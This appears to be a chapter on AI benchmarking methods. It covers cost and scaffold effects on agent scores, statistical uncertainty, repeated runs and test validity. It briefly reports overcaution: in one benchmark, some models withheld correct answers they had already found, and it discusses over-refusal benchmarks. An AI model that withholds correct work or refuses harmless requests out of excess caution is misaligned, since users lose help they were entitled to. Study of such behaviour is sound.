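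The papers on these agents credited their gains to planning, reflection and debugging, but didn't test a baseline that simply tried again. Kapoor and colleagues show only that the HumanEval scores were not evidence that these techniques helped, and they accept that the techniques may still help on harder problems.

The same group later built a leaderboard that records cost alongside accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine agent benchmarks. For each benchmark, it plots the Pareto frontier, the models that give the highest accuracy at some level of spending. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks.

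Setting a fixed budget can reverse a ranking. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Suppose an attempt costs $5 with GPT-5 and $1 with o4-mini. A laboratory with $100 and plenty of such tasks could expect to solve 6 with GPT-5 and 27 with o4-mini. If the laboratory had only one task and money to spare, GPT-5 would be the better choice.

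Prices also change, so a ranking by cost goes out of date even if the models stay the same. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Counting tokens avoids this problem but can produce a different frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier in only one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore publish both token counts and dollar costs.

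Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate before answering. In 21 of the leaderboard's 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy, so a developer can't assume that the highest setting shows a model at its best. The settings are also hard to match across companies, and two models set to "high" may be working under quite different limits. In these tests, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets behind its settings.

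A comparison can be unequal even when every model gets the same prompt. The prompt for the web-search benchmark AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Opus 4.1, followed it so cautiously that they withheld correct answers they had already found. Their scores therefore depended on how they interpreted the instruction as well as how well they searched.

### One model in several scaffolds

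An agent's score belongs to a model and a scaffold together. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested both on CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. Claude Code and Codex CLI are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
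| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The model maker's own | 92.3% | 94.9% |

A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would show Opus as almost twice as good. GPT-5.4 is ahead in the other two rows, but by only one task each time, so we can safely conclude only that Opus's large lead disappears. Reasoning settings also varied between some of these runs, but they can't explain GPT-5.4's fall from 94.9% to 51.3%, because both of those runs used the medium setting.

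A possible reason, based on the agents' logs, is that GPT-5.4 tried to read results off an image of a chart in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex CLI runs, where it usually took them from the program's text output. Reading charts worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Time limits also mattered. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 fixed a fault and computed the right answer, but the 45-minute limit expired before the system collected it.

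Several other 2026 studies found large effects from the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The thirty best submissions used different models but were only 8.8 points apart. Which of two scaffolds did better sometimes depended on the model, so subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold wouldn't recover a ranking of models. However, different teams built these systems at different times. Three submissions with the same named scaffold and model solved 198, 277 and 314 issues, so some of the range must come from work that the labels don't record.

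Experiments that control the conditions avoid that problem. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across scaffolds. This figure excludes attempts that crashed because of a software defect. If those attempts are counted as failures, the range is 14 points for Opus and 6 for GPT-5.5. The baseline scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

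*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the strategy setting in τ-bench, a customer-service test, and kept the tasks and the simulated customer fixed. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one strategy, but under another it scored 27 points lower than before and came last of three models. Each score came from only 15 tasks, so one task was worth nearly 7 points. The large drop is therefore better evidence that the setting matters than the small changes in ranking are.

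These comparisons mostly involve a few strong models, and rankings may be steadier across a wider range. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the order of agents on eight benchmarks stayed roughly the same when a new scaffold appeared. It argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard test. That is plausible, but a stable order across weak and strong models is little help in choosing between two leading ones.

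In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare how reliably complete systems and their underlying models can be ranked. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, on the nine benchmarks, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The same scores could therefore give a dependable ranking of systems but a poor ranking of the models inside them.

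More tasks would do little to fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a)

where σ²_M is the variance among the models, σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold limits reliability to 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has, while four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would have raised the estimate from 0.148 only to 0.153. These estimates are themselves uncertain, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

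### Equal conditions or best conditions

Both of GPT-5.4's scores on CORE-Bench are correct. Someone who has to use CORE-Agent should expect about 51.3%, and someone free to choose Codex CLI should expect about 94.9%. Evaluators have to choose between testing every model under the same conditions and testing each under its own best conditions, depending on the question they want to answer.

A researcher testing a new training method needs equal conditions, because otherwise the scaffold might be responsible for the gain. A company choosing a product needs to see each system under the best conditions its budget allows. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues call these model evaluation and downstream evaluation, and show how a test designed for one can mislead in the other. The benchmark NovelQA gives a model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues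 found that retrieval, in which the system looks up only the relevant passages, was about as accurate as this approach and cost half as much. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and processing the whole novel again for each question costs over 20 times as much as retrieval. NovelQA is a reasonable test of how well models handle long texts, but a developer who used it to plan a service for readers would badly misjudge the costs.

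A shared scaffold isn't always neutral, because its builders may have developed it with one company's models. If each model is instead tested with its own best set-up, the result depends on how hard someone looked for that set-up. Starace notes that the research organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and less on the others, and treats its published figures as lower bounds. A lower bound is useful for showing that a model can do something, but it is weak evidence that a model can't, which is often what a safety evaluator needs to know.

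A possible compromise is to follow Melis and colleagues' study of language models, which used the same tuner to choose settings separately for each design. A single learning rate would have favoured whichever design it suited. An evaluator of agents could similarly give every model the same scaffolds, practice tasks and spending limit, use the practice tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, and then score each model with its chosen scaffold on new tasks. This would cost more than testing with one scaffold, and the result would still depend on which scaffolds the evaluator offered.

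The practice tasks have to be separate from the test. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent, 82.1% in OpenCode and 89.7% in Claude Code. Nadgir and colleagues calculated that it would score 100% if it could use whichever scaffold succeeded on each task. The model could therefore solve every task with at least one scaffold, but no user could choose the right one each time without already knowing which attempts would succeed.

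## Random error in scores and comparisons

Suppose two systems attempt the same 500 tasks under equal conditions. System A solves 400 and system B solves 410. B's 2-percentage-point lead could be luck, because another 500 tasks of the same kind, or a second attempt at these, would give somewhat different scores.

### Where the luck comes in

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and mistakes in the test labels. The third includes a neural network's random starting weights. A number called the seed fixes these weights, so training with another seed gives a slightly different network. Language models add another source because they usually choose each word at random according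 to its probability, and the same model can therefore answer the same question differently each time. The grader's scores may vary too, especially if the grader is also a language model.

*AgentLens* (2026) measured variation between runs by running one coding agent five times on the same 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed formal checks, and the judge model's scores accounted for much less. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

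Which sources of random error matter depends on the claim. A company choosing between two finished models can ignore variation between training seeds, because it will use one of those models as already trained. A researcher who claims that a new training method is better needs several training runs of each method. Changing only the seed between runs may not be enough. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* cites a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues in which random starting weights caused much less variation than the split of the data into training and test sets.

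### How big a lead has to be

If a system solves a share p of n independently drawn tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is roughly how far the score typically falls from the system's true success rate. For A, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so A's runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula includes chance variation both in which tasks were drawn and in the system's single attempt at each task.

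B's standard error is 1.7 points. If the two systems had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, and the interval for B's lead would run from −2.9 to 6.9 points. But they attempted the same tasks, so we can compare them task by task:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 385 | 15 |
| A fails | 25 | 75 |

The systems had the same result on 460 tasks, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the other 40. Each task counts as +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 2 points, but its standard error is now about 1.3 points. This paired comparison is more precise because both systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The interval narrows to between −0.5 and 4.5 points, which still includes zero.

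McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommends, uses only the 40 disagreements. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. B would have needed 27 of the 40, a lead of 2.8 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold. The result doesn't show that the systems are equal either, since B could be more than 4 points better.

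Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the standard calculation to language models. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level, the number of tasks is about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the task-by-task differences, about 0.08 in this example. Detecting a true 2-point lead would take about 1,560 tasks, and a 1-point lead about 6,270. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks because δ is squared. With 500 tasks, the smallest lead that the comparison can reliably detect is about 3.5 points. Without pairing, even the 2-point lead would take about 6,000 tasks.

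Pairing requires each system's result on every task, but developers often publish only totals. Miller accepts the unpaired comparison in that case. Dietterich says researchers should never use it, because in some of his simulations it too often found differences that did not exist. In his tests on realistic data, its rate of false alarms was acceptable, but it often missed real differences, as the example would suggest.

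Contests often award prizes on much smaller margins. In a wheat-detection contest on Kaggle, three teams shared $15,000, and Pavão reports that the third- and fourth-place scores were 0.0001 apart.

These calculations treat A and B as finished systems. To compare the methods that produced them, Dietterich recommends training a model with each method ten times, if computing resources allow. For each of five different random splits, the researcher divides the data in half, trains on one half and tests on the other, then swaps the halves. That was practical for small classifiers in 1998, but few laboratories could train a large language model ten times to check one idea.

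### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent tasks. Suppose instead that the 500 tasks are five questions on each of 100 passages, and that B's 25 wins come from five passages and A's 15 from three. There are then effectively only eight independent disagreements, split 5 to 3. The standard error of B's lead rises from 1.3 to 2.8 points, which is larger than the standard error without pairing.

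That is the extreme case, in which the systems' results differ on all the questions about a passage or on none. In general, grouping multiplies the variance of a score by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation found in the results. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only about 10% larger than the ordinary one.

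Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school arithmetic problem, made by changing the details in a template. The standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary formula for confidence intervals gave about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time.

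In SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project are much less alike. Qiu estimates a typical ρ of 0.034, but the benchmark's 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, an average of 42 each. If the projects were equal in size, the design effect would be about 2.4, and the standard error of a score like A's would rise from 1.8 to 2.8 points. This correction is needed for claims about software projects in general, but not for claims about only those 12.

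Clustered methods also need enough clusters. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole projects, 95% intervals computed from two projects contained the right score 53% of the time. Intervals from one project never did, because a single project contains no information about how much projects differ. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ from earlier systems' published results, which brought coverage close to 95% for scores based on single attempts.

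To show that one learning method is generally better than another, researchers need to compare them on a sample of datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, therefore uses the number of datasets, not the number of test examples, as the sample size. By that standard, A and B's 500 tasks count as one dataset, so the sample size is one.

Averaging scores over unrelated datasets has the same drawbacks as averaging over the tasks in a combined ranking. Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the total ranks of the wins and the losses. In his example, the tuned version of a decision-tree program beat another version on ten of 14 datasets, lost on two and tied on two. The ranks added up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the other, with the ranks of the ties split between them. The difference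 was significant at the 5% level, which required the smaller total to be 21 or less.

Demšar found that between a quarter and half of the relevant papers at a leading machine learning conference from 1999 to 2003 used some statistical procedure to compare methods overall. Such checks are still uncommon. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

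### Small tests and the choice of population

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, which would imply that the model never fails. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, runs from about 84% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

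For A's 400 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the normal one, so the disagreement hardly affects the example. It matters more for paired or clustered comparisons on small tests, where Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods had the right coverage. Bayesian methods start from an assumed range of plausible accuracies and update it with the results. The main simulations drew the true accuracies from that same range, which gave the Bayesian methods an advantage. With other ranges, they generally still did at least as well as the normal method.

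In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published by NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. If A and B each gave the same answer every time they were asked the same question, B's benchmark accuracy would be exactly 2 points higher, with no sampling error, but it would still be uncertain whether B would also do better on other tasks. Miller's analysis is about generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, warns that the ordinary standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy.

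For generalized accuracy, the guidance suggests generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it depends on additional assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables of penguins and a set about formal logic. Results varied more from question to question in the penguin set, while the language models were less consistent on individual logic questions. Evaluators could therefore improve the penguin estimate by adding questions and the logic estimate by running more attempts at each question.

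All these methods assume that the questions are like a random sample from some population, which Miller calls hypothetical, but people rarely build benchmarks that way. A standard error doesn't account for changes like the drop in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, which was far larger than random sampling could explain.

### Running an agent more than once

Because an agent takes many actions in sequence, chance has more opportunities to affect the result. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces the advice to repeat runs back to 2018, when deep reinforcement learning researchers found that random variation made reported improvements hard to interpret.

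In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, with two settings for randomness. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so one run each of two agents could easily produce a 2-point gap by chance.

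Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words, but setting it to zero did not remove the variation. Small differences in how computers do the calculations can still change a word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose different words to describe its search. One run searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller, too, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

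Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures are for accuracy on the same 500 benchmark tasks. More runs can't remove the uncertainty about accuracy on other tasks. For example, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for new tasks is 2.1 points with one run, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 1.5 points.

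Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. An agent is much more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts than to succeed every time, as in the flight-rebooking example. Researchers call these probabilities pass@k and pass^k, respectively. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

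An average score of 80% isn't enough to calculate either figure. A might have an 80% chance on every task, or it might always solve 400 of them and never solve the other 100. In the second case, both figures would be 80%. DeepSWE-preview's results fall between these extremes. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

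To estimate these figures, evaluators run each task m times and count the successes, c. The share of k-run groups with no failures is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Evaluators average this share over the tasks to estimate pass^k, and average 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) to estimate pass@k.

### Fewer tasks, more assumptions

Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so agent benchmarks are often small. MLE-bench, for instance, has 75 Kaggle competitions. If A and B disagreed on 8% of them, as they did on the 500 tasks, the smallest lead the benchmark could reliably detect would be about 9 points.

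With a fixed number of attempts, trying new tasks reduces the error in the average score more than repeating old ones. For n tasks attempted K times each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance in difficulty between tasks and W is the variance between attempts at the same task. If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Attempting 500 tasks once then gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while attempting 100 tasks five times gives 3.4. Repeats are still needed to measure consistency, or when no more tasks are available.

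An item response model can make a small number of tasks more informative. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. An item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance. An item it has a 95% chance of answering gives about a fifth as much. The method therefore picks each new item to suit the model's estimated ability, much as some computerised school tests do.

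Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 language models and then tested six others at many stages of training. On MMLU, their method tracked progress with less noise than random selection while using a fiftieth as many items. It also better predicted how the models would rank on a related benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) similarly estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 selected ones.

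These savings depend on one number describing a model's ability on the whole benchmark, and on an item's difficulty being the same for every model. The second assumption is false if one of the models has memorised the answer. The savings also depend on local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. Questions about the same passage can violate this. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an agent's estimated ability partly reflects its scaffold.

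The method also needs many earlier results. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), Metabench drew on more than 5,000 language-model records, far more than exist for most agent benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found that a form of ordinary regression predicted full scores better than item response methods with results from 30 earlier models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that choosing items with an item response model did not reliably beat random choice for recovering a ranking, though the test was easy and random subsets also did well.

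The results were worse on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) used eight agents' results to choose 32 tasks, predicted a ninth agent's score from those tasks, and repeated this with each of the nine agents held out in turn. The predictions were off by an average of 8.1 points when tasks were selected using item response theory, compared with 5.9 when they were selected at random. Balancing the random selection by difficulty reduced the error to 5.1 points and required no model of ability.

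## Whether a test measures what its name says

More tasks and more runs reduce the random error in a score, but they can't show that a test called "reasoning" measures reasoning. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose problems come from a popular tutorial website. Its scores barely change from run to run, but the top models are the ones trained on that website. The benchmark reliably measures how well models remember the site's solutions.

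Reasoning is a construct, an ability that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. Psychologists had the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, and machine learning researchers have borrowed their methods.

### Four kinds of evidence about GSM8K

In the early 1950s, a committee of American psychologists worked out what test makers should check before publishing a test. Some checks compare the test with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. For a test meant to pick good typists, the criterion could be typing speed a year later. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with qualities, or constructs, for which no single criterion is good enough. It proposed treating the test as part of a theory that states how the construct should relate to other measures and to later events. If people score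 no higher on an anxiety test just before an operation than on an ordinary day, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) objected to treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate types that could substitute for one another. He wanted a single judgement of validity that also considered the social consequences of using the scores. On this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

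GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, can illustrate the main kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a phenomenon ("multi-step mathematical reasoning"), a task (short answers to word problems) and a metric (an exact match with the right answer).

Content validity depends on how well a test's items cover the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers everyday arithmetic well, but it has no proofs or geometry, which most people would include in mathematical reasoning. Experts have to judge coverage by reading the items, because no statistic can establish it.

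Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. The Stanford chapter pairs GSM8K with MATH, a set of competition problems, because models that do well on one should do well on the other. The best models solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so this comparison depends almost entirely on weaker models.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Suppose that across 50 models, GSM8K has a rank correlation of 0.90 with MATH and 0.89 with a test of everyday knowledge, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Better models may do better at everything, in which case the 0.90 is weak evidence that GSM8K measures mathematics in particular.

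A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome that somebody cares about. A school that wants a model to mark homework could try several models for a term, count each one's mistakes, and check whether the models with higher GSM8K scores made fewer. The school needs this evidence most, but it takes the most work to collect because someone has to measure the outcome.

A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something else. GSM8K has both faults. It omits most of mathematics, and some models' scores were probably due in part to memorised questions.

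### Shortcuts in pictures and sentences

If most of the cows in a photograph collection are standing on grass, a classifier can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Testing it on a random held-out portion of the collection can't expose this shortcut, because most of the cows in those photographs are standing on grass too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites worry about such spurious correlations as one reason researchers began asking for more than accuracy on held-out data.

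In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues separated the objects in images from their backgrounds and recombined them. Classifiers could often name the right class from the background alone. The most easily misled models misclassified nearly nine in ten images when the background was chosen to fool them. But more accurate models tended to rely on backgrounds less, so higher benchmark scores partly reflected better object recognition.

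Language datasets had shortcuts as well. In SNLI, a standard test of inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Answering should require reading both. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It answered about 67% of SNLI correctly and 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, although guessing would get about a third right.

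The clues came from how people wrote the items. Workers saw a first sentence and made up a second one for each label. If the first was "A man is playing a guitar on stage", an easy way to contradict it was to write "Nobody is playing music". Words such as "nobody" and "no" therefore pointed to a contradiction whatever the first sentence was. The same kind of worker wrote the training and test items, so the clues worked on both.

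The experiment showed that a program could get 67% without comparing the sentences. It didn't show how heavily a more accurate model relied on the same clues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues tested the leading models of the time on the items that their classifier, which saw only one sentence of each pair, had got wrong. The models did considerably worse on those items. Some of the items may also have been harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on shortcuts.

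### Benchmarks named after abilities

ImageNet's contest tested image classification, which is close to the job its systems did. A language model can do thousands of jobs, too many to test them all. Freiesleben and Zezulka see this as a good reason to test abilities, since a score for "legal reasoning" could inform many users whose tasks no benchmark covers. But the score has to apply to tasks that look unlike the test items.

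A test's name alone is a poor guide to which tasks it covers. Microsoft Research's *ADeLe*, a summary of work on measuring abilities, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. In 2021, Raji and colleagues objected to benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. In a passage that *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes, they called this framing "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" because it hides the particular choices that went into the data and encourages people to misuse models.

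Bean and colleagues measured how widespread the problem is. They used keywords and a language model to filter 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then had 29 expert reviewers examine the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half, 53.4%, gave any evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks resembled real coding could count. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of a similar phenomenon, the minimum needed to check convergent validity.

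The reviewers' measurements were uncertain too. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes judgement, so 47.8% is best read as "roughly half". The broader finding, that many benchmarks come with little evidence about what they measure, would hold even if that figure were off by a few percentage points.

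*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on this review to conclude that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a missing justification leaves a benchmark's validity unknown, and researchers can still investigate it after publication.

### Which tests agree with each other

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was said to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer formats. If the names are accurate, two reasoning tests should agree more with each other than with a knowledge test.

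Rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests agreed about as well across the two groups as within them. Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers. They gave each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each, and compared how well the two methods predicted held-back answers. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 when the pair was a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning tests. By this measure, a reasoning test had at least as much in common with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test.

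Safety tests had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues say "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours, so they don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly built. But a developer who reports a single bias benchmark can't assume another would rank the models similarly.

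BBQ is the bias benchmark that companies report most often. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the text supports. On average, BBQ accuracy had a correlation with reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A new model may therefore score higher on BBQ because it reasons better.

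In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses facts such as age, race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may therefore score worse. Rankings on this test correlated negatively with rankings on knowledge tests, and this correlation was stronger than the one with bias tests.

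A test's format also affected which other tests it resembled. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests in which a language model judged free-form answers. In a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

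Tests of refusal and over-refusal worked more as their designers intended. Over-refusal tests measure how often models turn down harmless requests, and models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as distinct concepts, but general caution alone could produce the same pattern, because a model that refused everything would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal. Reporting both scores is useful either way, since one alone would reward extreme caution or extreme compliance.

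Differences in model size could also explain the results for reasoning and knowledge. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide could make tests of distinct abilities agree. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, but height doesn't measure vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of overall ability before comparing the tests. Their study shows that these benchmarks separate reasoning from knowledge poorly across a wide range of models, but the two could still be different abilities.

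### Measuring general ability

The Stanford AIMS Lab explains why correlations between scores on many tests can't show whether one general ability causes them all. Suppose two mathematics tests and two language tests all correlate with one another. A general ability might affect all four, or separate mathematical and linguistic abilities might be correlated. Both theories can imply the same correlations between scores. Researchers could learn more by changing a cause, for example by training a model on mathematics alone and checking which scores improve.

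Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate abilities from model size. Kearns analyzed the results of thousands of models on 19 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language puzzles. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, found one dominant factor. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale and added model size to the equations, the analysis instead found three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that "general ability" had mostly been a stand-in for size.

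But Kearns also reports that the logistic scale alone, without model size, produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale is therefore enough to explain why the dominant factor disappeared. All three factors in the final model still rose with model size. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that a single general ability lies behind the scores, but it is weaker evidence that model size explains why there seemed to be one.

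To test the method's predictions, Kearns left out one kind of task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict scores on the task left out. These are the average squared errors on the test data, where lower is better:

| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's ability estimates | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws, an earlier way of summarising benchmark scores | 1.473 |
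| Model size alone | 3.561 |

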